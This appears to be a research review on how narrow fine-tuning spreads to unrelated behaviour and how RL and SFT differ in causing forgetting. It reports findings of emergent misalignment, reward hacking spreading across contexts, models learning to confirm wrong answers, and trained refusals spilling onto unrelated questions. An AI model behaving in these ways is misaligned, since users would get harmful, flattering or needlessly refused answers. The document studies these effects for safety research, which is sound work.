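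Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide related evidence from models of realistic size, mainly two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. They compared activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on narrow data such as risky financial advice. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for both kinds of prompt in similar directions, and the shifts were more alike where the activations had overlapped more before training. Overlap in activations isn't the same as overlap in gradients, but this pattern is what we would expect if the geometric account were correct.

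The size of the error $r$ may explain the result of the educational control. A model asked for insecure code as teaching material may well write it already, so training has little error to remove and the weights need not change much. When the request is innocent, the model is unlikely to answer with insecure code, so the required change is larger. This is a conjecture, because the change of context also alters the gradients.

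Springer and colleagues argue that zero overlap with the sensitive directions at the start wouldn't guarantee safety either. The gradients change as the weights move, and if the new task's loss is curved in a particular way, the path bends towards those directions. Under their conditions, the displacement in those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the displacement. The lower bound on the damage therefore grows with the fourth power of time, so training twice as long early on multiplies it by 16. The theory assumes that the starting model is already optimal at the behaviour being protected. If it is right, gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that would alter protected behaviour, can fail when the directions to protect are computed only once. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also reports that harmless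 fine-tuning damaged safety even when no training example had gradients that conflicted with safety.

### Tokens that every prompt shares

None of this identifies what a question about finance and a remark about boredom have in common inside a language model. Zhao and colleagues propose that it is the chat template, the text that software adds around every user message. The template has a prefix before the message and a postfix after it that marks where the answer begins. The prefix often includes a default system prompt, such as a line giving the model's name or the date. These tokens are identical in every training example and in every later conversation. Under the piggyback hypothesis, fine-tuning attaches the trained behaviour partly to these shared tokens, so the behaviour also appears when they surround unrelated questions.

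Zhao and colleagues trained models on incorrect financial advice and tested them on general questions. A judge scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. They first replaced randomly chosen tokens in one part of the prompt with similar ones, such as the capitalised form of a lowercase word. As a model processes a prompt, each attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token, and these feed into the computation for all later tokens. In a second, more targeted intervention, the researchers overwrote the keys and values of the prefix with those from the model before fine-tuning and left everything else unchanged.

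| Average alignment score on general questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, normal prompt | 39.7 | 40.8 |
| Tokens of the question replaced | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Tokens of the postfix replaced | 44.2 | 49.5 |
| Tokens of the prefix replaced | 73.2 | 65.5 |
| Prefix keys and values from the original model | 86.5 | 90.4 |

The fine-tuned Llama model's misbehaviour depended far more on the text around the question than on the question itself. In one example, a user wrote "hey I feel bored" and the model recommended investing in cryptocurrency. After small changes to the prefix, including a different year in a date, it suggested online games. When the researchers instead replaced the words of the question with random ones, the model still misbehaved, and its score stayed low at 34.2.

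Overwriting the keys and values provides the stronger evidence. A model processes text from left to right, so the prefix's keys and values are fixed before the question arrives, and any push towards misbehaviour in them must apply to every question. The recovery was about as large for training sets of 50 examples as for 5,000. The intervention shows that the misbehaviour depends on the altered prefix, but not that the altered prefix would be enough to corrupt the original model. In Llama the intervention also raised the score on financial questions from 22.8 to 70.0, so the prefix carried much of the trained behaviour itself as well as its spread to unrelated questions.

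Fine-tuning seems to attach the behaviour to whichever shared tokens are available, which aren't always in the prefix. In Qwen3 8B, which has no fixed default system prompt, overwriting the postfix restored alignment but overwriting the prefix did not. When the prefix was removed during training, Qwen2.5 and Llama still became misaligned on general questions, with scores of 51.9 and 44.0. Overwriting the postfix raised these to 88.5 and 80.1. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because when one set of shared tokens turns out not to matter, another may.

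The forum post *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* trained models on misaligned chats prefixed with strange system prompts that ordinary conversations don't contain. Misbehaviour on general questions fell, but the models still misbehaved on topics like those in training and whenever the strange prompt was present. One would expect this if the behaviour becomes associated with the tokens that accompany it in training.

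### Fine-tuning with the shared tokens held still

If shared tokens carry the behaviour, training can try to keep it out of them. Zhao and colleagues' method, token-regularised fine-tuning (TReFT), adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever the keys and values of the chosen tokens drift from their original values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P}\left(\frac{\|k_t^{l} - \bar{k}_t^{l}\|^2}{\|\bar{k}_t^{l}\|^2} + \frac{\|v_t^{l} - \bar{v}_t^{l}\|^2}{\|\bar{v}_t^{l}\|^2}\right).$$

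The sums run over the model's $N$ layers and the set $P$ of protected tokens. Here $k$ and $v$ are the current keys and values, bars mark the originals, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The prefix is the same for every question, so its original keys and values need to be computed only once.

The researchers tested the method by trying to make models give bad advice in only one field. A good result is therefore a low alignment score in that field, which shows that the model learned what it was taught, and a high score elsewhere. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B trained on bad legal advice.

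| Training method | General questions (higher is better) | Legal questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 47.5 | 13.3 |
| Mixing in good answers from other fields | 64.1 | 15.3 |
| KL penalty on those good answers | 68.8 | 20.3 |
| TReFT on the prefix | 85.6 | 27.7 |
| TReFT on all tokens | 91.5 | 76.9 |

Applying TReFT to the prefix recovered most of the alignment on general questions but moderately weakened the intended change. Protecting every token prevented spillover mainly by keeping the model from learning. The choice of tokens therefore matters more than the presence of a penalty. Results were similar for other fields and models, with some exceptions. For example, mixing in good answers did slightly better for Qwen2.5 32B trained on health advice.

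TReFT also worked for narrow behaviours that companies might want. The researchers trained models to decline legal questions, call a search tool for medical questions and refuse financial questions. After ordinary SFT, these behaviours appeared on 68%, 52% and 91% of unrelated questions, respectively. TReFT lowered the rates to 20%, 29% and 47%, an average relative reduction of 54.3%, without changing the behaviour on the intended topics. A model that refuses 47% of unrelated questions would still be of little use as a general assistant.

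Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues is relevant to the loss of answer length described in *InstructReplay*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions with a single name or term, and its answers to general questions shrank to an average of 17 words. When they restored the original prefix keys and values, the general answers averaged 253 words, while the factual answers stayed at about two words. The model could still write full answers, but the altered prefix was suppressing that ability. With TReFT applied during training, the general answers averaged 187 words.

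### Whether small adapters make spillover worse

FAR.AI hypothesised that the cause was LoRA, the method Betley and colleagues used, which trains a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. The adapter has limited capacity to build new features for writing insecure code, so it amplifies a feature the model already has, such as a malicious persona that would write such code.

If the hypothesis is correct, misalignment should peak at an intermediate adapter rank (the number of columns in the matrix $A$), because an adapter with a very low rank can change little and one with a very high rank can learn the task directly. FAR.AI trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times each. As rank increased, the model's error on unseen insecure code fell steadily, while average misalignment rose until about rank 50 and then declined.

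This supports the hypothesis only weakly. Only around 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions produced most of them, so a few odd responses can change the curve's shape. Several other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment at high ranks remained statistically significant, which it shouldn't if limited capacity were the only cause. Above rank 192, the researchers also had to store the model at lower precision to fit it into memory, so precision changed along with rank. The better-trained models more often answered in fragments of code, which the judge tended to mark as incoherent. Those answers were then excluded from the count, which could account for part of the decline.

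Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that broad misalignment doesn't require LoRA's limited capacity. They trained all the weights of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B on bad financial advice, and both models became broadly misaligned, with scores of 49.1 and 53.1. These models are far smaller than the one FAR.AI used, so LoRA may still make the problem worse at some ranks.

FAR.AI offers a broader explanation that doesn't depend on LoRA: gradient-based training tends towards simple solutions, and a general change of personality may be a simpler way to fit the data than a rule such as "write insecure code, but only when asked for code". Zhang and colleagues summarise work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), which found that models learn general misalignment more efficiently than narrow misalignment, and that the general kind is more stable. Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by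 training Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raise the rate to push the model out of its current solution. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss.

Narrower solutions exist, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reach them. TReFT does, producing models that misbehave on legal questions and score 85.6 elsewhere. Simplicity in this sense is harder to define than the shortest update in the two-weight model, where anyone can calculate which solution gradient descent will reach. Until someone can predict which of two behaviours is simpler for a given model, the explanation mostly describes results after the fact.

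### How the explanations fit together

The geometric account and the piggyback hypothesis are compatible. Every prompt contains the same template tokens, so changing how the model processes them affects all prompts, which is one way large overlap could arise. The hypothesis gives researchers a place to intervene, and the theorem gives a reason why penalizing the overall size of the update wouldn't be enough.

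Explanations based on personas fit a different set of findings. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed a small set of weights associated with misalignment in one field, then fine-tuned the model on bad examples from another. Broad misalignment fell, which suggests that different harmful data sets act on some of the same weights. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Three of the five most implicated locations recurred in every misaligned model examined. A persona could consist of these shared parts, and the altered prefix could activate it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bias in the prefix may correspond to a persona.

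Accounts differ on whether the shared tokens themselves are essential. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a special prefix, such as one describing a playful mentor, as it would under its default prefix. Then they trained a new behaviour under the special prefix only. In all nine conditions, the behaviour spread more widely than it did without the first step. For reward hacking under the mentor prefix, the measure of how narrowly the behaviour stayed with its prefix fell from 18.5 points to about zero. The special prefix had the same wording with and without the first step, so shared wording can't explain the difference. How similarly the model treats two contexts appears to matter, and identical template tokens may be the most common reason it treats them alike.

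The effect on unrelated behaviour also depends on which layers the update changes. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares models in which training changed only three neighbouring layers. When models behaved unsafely at the same rate on the training topic, changing earlier layers led to more unsafe behaviour on other topics than changing later ones. An early layer's output feeds into all the layers after it, so a change there can affect unrelated answers in more ways.

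Some of what looks like a new persona may be the model forgetting its earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written for a question-and-answer site. The most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach malice, so forgetting may explain part of the effect. Forgetting would need a different remedy, because keeping a new behaviour out of the template tokens doesn't necessarily preserve an old one.

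## Does training on a model's own outputs preserve its abilities?

Many solutions can fit the same training examples, and which one fine-tuning reaches depends partly on where the answers come from. In SFT, a person or another model usually wrote them, whereas RL uses on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy data leads a model to a solution close to its starting point, and that this is why models forget less with RL than with SFT.

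They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tasks that require calling software tools. Their RL method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt (here 64) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0, and they used no KL penalty. For SFT, they used the same prompts with correct answers from other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They tested the model's existing abilities on six benchmarks: HellaSwag, MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

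Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models at different settings and compared the best trade-offs that RL and SFT achieved between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. RL raised accuracy on the new task with little change in the old scores, whereas SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a steep drop in old abilities. When they repeated SFT on the chemistry task with larger versions of Qwen, at 7 and 14 billion parameters, the models started from higher scores but also lost old abilities as their chemistry improved.

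### Separating on-policy data from negative examples

RL differs from SFT both in where the answers come from and in how it learns from wrong answers, by making them less likely. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
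| Answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest as SFT would. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which raises the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones from another model, forgot about as much as SFT. At the same chemistry accuracy, the two on-policy methods also stayed closer to the starting model than the other two. Negative examples therefore can't explain why the on-policy methods forgot less, at least on this task and model.

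### Distance from the starting model as a predictor

The search for a quantity that predicts forgetting required far more training runs than were practical with language models, so the researchers used a small image network that had learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit. A 6 could therefore be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and the task had many perfect solutions. One version of SFT taught the network to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RL rewarded any correct label.

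Forgetting followed a single curve for all the methods when plotted against the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, measured on the digit images. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.96). Divergence from the new model to the old one predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Measures of weight change reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and measures of activation change about 0.5.

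In the language models, the same kind of curve had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. That may be right, but factors absent from a ten-label image task could also contribute.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the image task to test directly whether imitation itself causes forgetting. For each image, they calculated which correct distribution of labels was closest to the starting network's own. When they ran SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution, the network forgot less than with RL. This suggests that forgetting depends on which correct answers a model imitates. Nobody can calculate the oracle distribution for free-form text, but the outputs of an RL-trained model are a rough substitute. In a further test, SFT on these outputs matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

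### Why RL tends towards a nearby solution

Suppose a model answers a question with A, B, C or D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and both A and B are correct. If we sample from the model and keep only the correct answers, A and B stay in their old proportion of 4 to 1. A model that matches the kept samples gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Its divergence from new to old is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

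No other model that is always correct is closer by this measure. Imitating a teacher who always answers B also makes the model always correct, but the divergence is then $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$.

The smallest possible divergence between the starting model and a perfect solution depends only on how often the starting model was already right. It is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ in the example and 4.61 for a model that is right 1% of the time. RL should therefore preserve more of the model's abilities when a task mostly requires choosing among answers the model already gives than when it requires something new.

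The theorem in *RL's Razor* extends this to repeated training. In each round, the model samples answers, the wrong ones drop out, and training fits the model to the rest. Under the theorem's conditions, the process converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $P^*$ is the set of distributions that are always correct, and $\Pi$ is the set that the model can represent. Rewards must be 0 or 1, $\Pi$ must contain a perfect solution and have a particular geometric form, and each round must fit the kept samples almost completely. Neural networks generally don't have the required form, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

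Ordinary RL also takes a small step in each round instead of fitting the samples completely, which can change where it ends up. In the exact RL update that *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* uses, the score behind each correct answer rises in proportion to its current probability. If each answer in our example had its own adjustable score, A's would at first rise four times as fast as B's, and A's lead would grow beyond 4 to 1. The divergence would end up above the minimum of 0.69 but below 0.92, its value if the model always answered A. This is still far below 2.30.

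The theorem and the experiments also use different divergences. The theorem minimises divergence from new to old, while the best predictor of forgetting was divergence from old to new. In the example, the latter is infinite for any perfect model, because a perfect model gives no probability to C and D, which had half of it under the old model. Among models that are right, say, 98% of the time, the closest to the old model by either measure is the one that keeps A and B at 4 to 1 and C and D at 3 to 2. So when a model can represent any distribution, the order of the two distributions doesn't change the best solution. In a real network, where all answers share the same weights, the two minima can differ, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the better predictor.

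The theorem also does not explain why divergence on chemistry questions should predict losses in programming. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism for this. One possible mechanism is overlap between the gradients of old and new tasks, as in the geometric account of spillover.

### A second comparison, with more models

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RL on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on harder mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. Llama 3.3 70B generated the answers used for SFT. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

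| Gain / drop | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT improved both models' instruction following more, but it always did more damage to their other abilities. The damage extended to ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat answers with GPT-4's, the original Llama 8B won 41.6% of comparisons. It won none after SFT on Countdown and 42.0% after RL on Countdown. The fall to zero suggests that the SFT model had stopped writing conversational answers altogether.

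GRPO included a KL penalty in these runs, but removing it made little difference except when the Llama models were trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. It learned less than GRPO and forgot similarly little on MMLU and Countdown, though Llama 8B lost 7.7 points after training on IFEval. These results support the conclusion of the four-way test.

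### Why sampling once is not enough

Training on a model's own outputs can still damage its other abilities. Chen and colleagues had the starting model answer each training question five times, then ran SFT on the correct answers, a method they call Self-SFT. In the A-to-D example, this amounts to training on the 0.8 and 0.2 distribution, which should keep the model close to its starting point. But after Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on a larger model's answers and 0.3 after RL. The divergence from the old model to the new one was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after RL.

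A likely reason is that the 0.8 and 0.2 distribution describes an unlimited supply of samples. With at most five answers per question and two passes over them, a model can learn those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. RL avoids this repetition by drawing new samples at every step. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but results from another method they tested fit it. Iterative-SFT collects new answers from the current model only at the start of each pass through the questions, so it takes less compute than RL. It was at least as accurate as ordinary SFT and caused mild forgetting or none. Training on a model's own outputs preserved its abilities only when the outputs came from a fairly recent version of the model.

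### Whether divergence predicts forgetting elsewhere

Across Chen and colleagues' models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. For each task and small model they list, RL caused the least divergence and the least forgetting. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one that caused less divergence often caused more forgetting, as Self-SFT did compared with ordinary SFT for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU.

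Divergences are also hard to compare between tasks. RL on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in the same Llama model without any drop in performance, whereas Self-SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of only 3.0 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a drop of 14.0 points. Pooling such different tasks would weaken the correlation even if divergence predicted forgetting well within each one. The result makes divergence less useful as a general measure of forgetting, but it doesn't contradict the finding that RL causes less forgetting.

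Other tests also gave mixed results. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on GSM8K with a wide range of settings. Scores for safety and helpfulness fell as divergence from the starting model grew, though they fell less in larger models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each combination of model and task had only six data points.

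Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a direct counterexample in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. Their RL-trained Qwen 2.5 3B kept more of its old abilities than the SFT version despite a larger divergence. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that had mattered for the original model's science answers, compared with 52% after SFT. But they applied RL to the model that had already been through SFT, and measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one. The result therefore casts doubt on divergence as a general predictor of forgetting, but it doesn't replicate Shenfeld and colleagues' test.

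### What the training target contains

On a common theoretical view, RL should cause more forgetting than SFT. SFT minimises divergence from the example answers to the model, which penalises giving low probability to any of them and so should spread the model's probability widely. RL with a KL penalty minimises divergence from the model to an ideal distribution, which allows the model to concentrate on a few good answers and give low probability to the rest.

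Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where old knowledge and the new task are two separate bell curves. When the model was a single bell curve, RL forgot slightly more than SFT, as expected. By the time the model had learned the new task, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve under RL and 0.64 under SFT. When the model had two curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, RL moved the new curve into place and left the old one largely intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. RL also began to forget when the new task was further from the model's starting position.

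Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-curve simulation into theorems. Let $\beta$ be the share of probability that the model gives to old behaviour. If old and new answers never coincide, and the model already describes each kind perfectly, the SFT loss on new examples alone is

$$\ln \frac{1}{1-\beta}.$$

The SFT loss is 1.39 when the old share is 0.75, and it falls to zero as the old share falls to zero. SFT therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even though the model had it exactly right. The corresponding RL loss is zero at the desired share, say 0.75, and 1.39 when the old behaviour is gone.

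This result supports the claim that RL forgets less, but on-policy sampling isn't the only reason, because the RL target in the theorem contains the old behaviour and the SFT data doesn't. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT examples show the old behaviour, the optimal share of old behaviour becomes $\lambda$ instead of zero. The old behaviour enters the RL target through a KL penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use one, and Chen and colleagues could mostly remove theirs. The theorems also leave out prompts. A language model can give only chemistry answers to chemistry questions and still write programs when asked, so an old share of zero on the new prompts need not mean that it has forgotten anything.

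*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* offers a mechanism that does include prompts. Its idealised classifier outputs the most probable phrase, and several phrases can express the same answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60%, split evenly between "yes" and "correct", and the wrong answer has 40%, all on "no". The classifier outputs "no", because "yes" and "correct" have only 30% each. This can't happen while each answer's probability is spread evenly over the same number of phrases. SFT on a teacher's favourite phrases makes the spread uneven, but RL doesn't.

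In this model, the harm is temporary, and the errors on both tasks disappear if SFT continues for long enough in small enough steps. In simulations of eight tasks in a row, the gap between the methods vanished when the teacher had no favourite phrases and each update averaged over a very large number of prompts. With only 25 prompts per task, RL made errors too, though fewer than SFT at every learning rate. The theory agrees with *RL's Razor* but covers only the narrow case of a model that starts with no preference among phrases. Real models have such preferences, and RL can strengthen them, as it did with A over B.

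### Learning rate as a rival explanation

If models forget during SFT because of how developers usually run it, gentler settings might be enough to prevent the forgetting. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base with LoRA on GSM8K and tested it on TruthfulQA and part of MMLU. The harsh SFT run used five passes over the data and a high learning rate.

| Accuracy | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
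|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| RL | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

Mild SFT learned more than RL and forgot no more, which contradicts any claim that SFT must forget. Nie also measured how far the models' outputs had drifted by comparing their vocabulary. Drift was nearly the same for harsh SFT (0.01093) and RL (0.01098), although only harsh SFT did much damage. Comparing vocabulary is a cruder measure than KL divergence, so the result doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues' curve. The study also used only one very small model and a minimal version of RL.

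A larger challenge comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every token. Researchers can change which model writes the answers while keeping everything else the same. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) did this with a Llama 3.2 1B student and Llama 3.1 8B teachers trained on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Whichever model wrote the answers, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at five times that rate. In a finer sweep on the arithmetic task, training on the teacher's answers caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's own in nearly every comparison.

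However, learning rate can't easily explain the results in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT at five rates from $10^{-5}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$ and built their frontier from the best results. Chen and colleagues lowered the rate for Self-SFT from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$, which reduced forgetting but left the model less accurate on the new task than at the higher rate, even after ten passes instead of two. Piskorz and colleagues' students did reach full accuracy at the low rate with one form of the loss, but they learned from a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry far more information than one example answer.

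The theorem also depends on a reward of 0 or 1, which accepts any correct answer, whereas distillation trains the model to match the teacher's distribution. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that a related method, on-policy self-distillation, doesn't share RL's tendency to find the nearest solution, even though the model writes all the answers. Piskorz and colleagues' results therefore limit the claim about on-policy data but don't refute the one about RL. It is still unclear whether well-tuned SFT could close the remaining gap. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), whose subtitle says that SFT "forgets far less than you think", points out that some studies of forgetting used fixed training settings or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task.

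### RL over a sequence of tasks

Most of these experiments train a model on one new task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept both images and text, on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the models did poorly at first, because older ones may have been in the pretraining data, making them easier to retain. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO. The last column shows the average score on 11 benchmarks of general abilities, on which the original model averaged 59.5%.

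| | Accuracy right after learning each task | Accuracy after all five tasks | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |

RL clearly caused forgetting, which contradicts the view that it is immune. Accuracy on the learned tasks fell by 10.9 points with GRPO and 14.1 with GSPO, compared with 22.5 with SFT. *RL's Razor* predicts only that RL will cause a smaller loss than SFT, and small losses can accumulate over several tasks. Also, when a model initially does badly on a task, even the nearest solution is further from the starting model.

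Luo and colleagues' objection to the divergence curve is that it uses the wrong prompts. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is the average divergence per token from old to new, measured on the old task. With rewards of 0 or 1, answers of 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, accuracy can fall by at most 10 points. At 0.01 per token, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. A large divergence on old prompts therefore permits forgetting but doesn't imply it, which is consistent with Rojas Nunez and colleagues' counterexample.

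Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on new prompts because a general-purpose model has too many old tasks to check. Luo and colleagues argue that this works only when the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones. A KL penalty in GRPO has the same weakness, since training computes it on the current task. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, adding this penalty consistently reduced how much the models learned and did not reliably improve final accuracy across the three model sizes.

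Continual Policy Optimization uses a penalty as a proxy for divergence on old tasks, without needing the old data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises moving them again during later tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.7% right after learning each task and 67.3% after the final task. Penalising the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, about the same as GSPO without a penalty. On the 11 general benchmarks, the model trained with Continual Policy Optimization scored 64.3%, above the original model's 59.5%.

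## Training methods that hold the rest of the model in place

Fine-tuning examples specify what should change in a model, but not what should stay the same. Developers can add protective examples, which show behaviour worth keeping. During training, they hold the model's answers, output probabilities, internal representations or loss fixed on these examples, depending on the method.

### What each method adds to training

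Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ be the usual loss on the new examples and $A$ the set of protective examples. The simplest method mixes the two sets, and a larger $\lambda$ gives the protective examples more weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(A).$$

A KL penalty instead keeps the model's output probabilities $\pi$ close to those of the reference model, $\pi_0$:

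$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in A}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x))\right].$$

Representation matching goes one level deeper and penalises changes in the activations $h^{l}$ at each of the model's $N$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in A}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \|h^{l}(x) - h_0^{l}(x)\|^2\right].$$

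Gradient projection leaves the loss alone and edits the update. If $g_T$ is the gradient on the new task and $g_A$ the gradient on the protective examples, training uses only the part of $g_T$ at right angles to $g_A$:

$$g_T' = g_T - \frac{g_T \cdot g_A}{\|g_A\|^2}\, g_A.$$

In the two-weight model used earlier to explain spillover, a developer wanted to raise the output at $(1,1)$ without changing the output at $(1,0)$. The first output rises fastest when the weights move in the direction $(1,1)$, and the second when they move in the direction $(1,0)$. Removing the component along $(1,0)$ from $(1,1)$ leaves $(0,1)$, the update that ordinary gradient descent misses. This update leaves the output at $(1,0)$ exactly unchanged because the model is linear. In a neural network, the protection holds only for small steps.

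Mixing and the KL penalty are more closely related than their formulas suggest. If the reference model wrote the protective answers, the expected loss from mixing them in is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\ln \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) + H(\pi_0),$$

where $H(\pi_0)$, the entropy of the reference model's answers, doesn't change during training. With an unlimited supply of such answers, mixing is therefore a KL penalty, only with the two models in the opposite order. If someone else wrote the answers, mixing pulls the model towards that writer's habits, while a KL penalty pulls it back towards its own.

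### Seven methods with few protective examples

In 2025, researchers compared seven methods, including these four, with few protective examples available. They first trained Qwen3 8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medical questions. As protective examples, they used about 300 answers from a dataset of helpful, honest and harmless responses. The original model's answers never scored below 80 out of 100 for alignment, so they counted any answer below 80 as misaligned.

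Simply mixing protective examples into the training data didn't stop the misalignment from spreading. The model learned those examples without behaving well in general. When the researchers gave the examples enough weight to prevent the spread, the model learned less of the intended task. A KL penalty on the same examples balanced the two goals better than mixing or the more sophisticated methods did, and longer training improved the balance further. Even then, stronger protection somewhat reduced performance on the new task.

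The second test used data that contained no bad behaviour. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always right. The model got better at this task and also at finding remainders, which the data never mentioned explicitly. But it also began to confirm wrong answers, even on questions it could answer correctly when asked directly. The habit spread to other mathematics and, more weakly, to capital cities and medical advice.

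As protection, the researchers added examples in which the assistant rejects a false claim about a capital city. These examples were far from the training task and did not cure the habit on greatest common divisors. Only examples about greatest common divisors did. The results for this model varied widely between runs, so they are weak evidence for an exact ranking of the methods.

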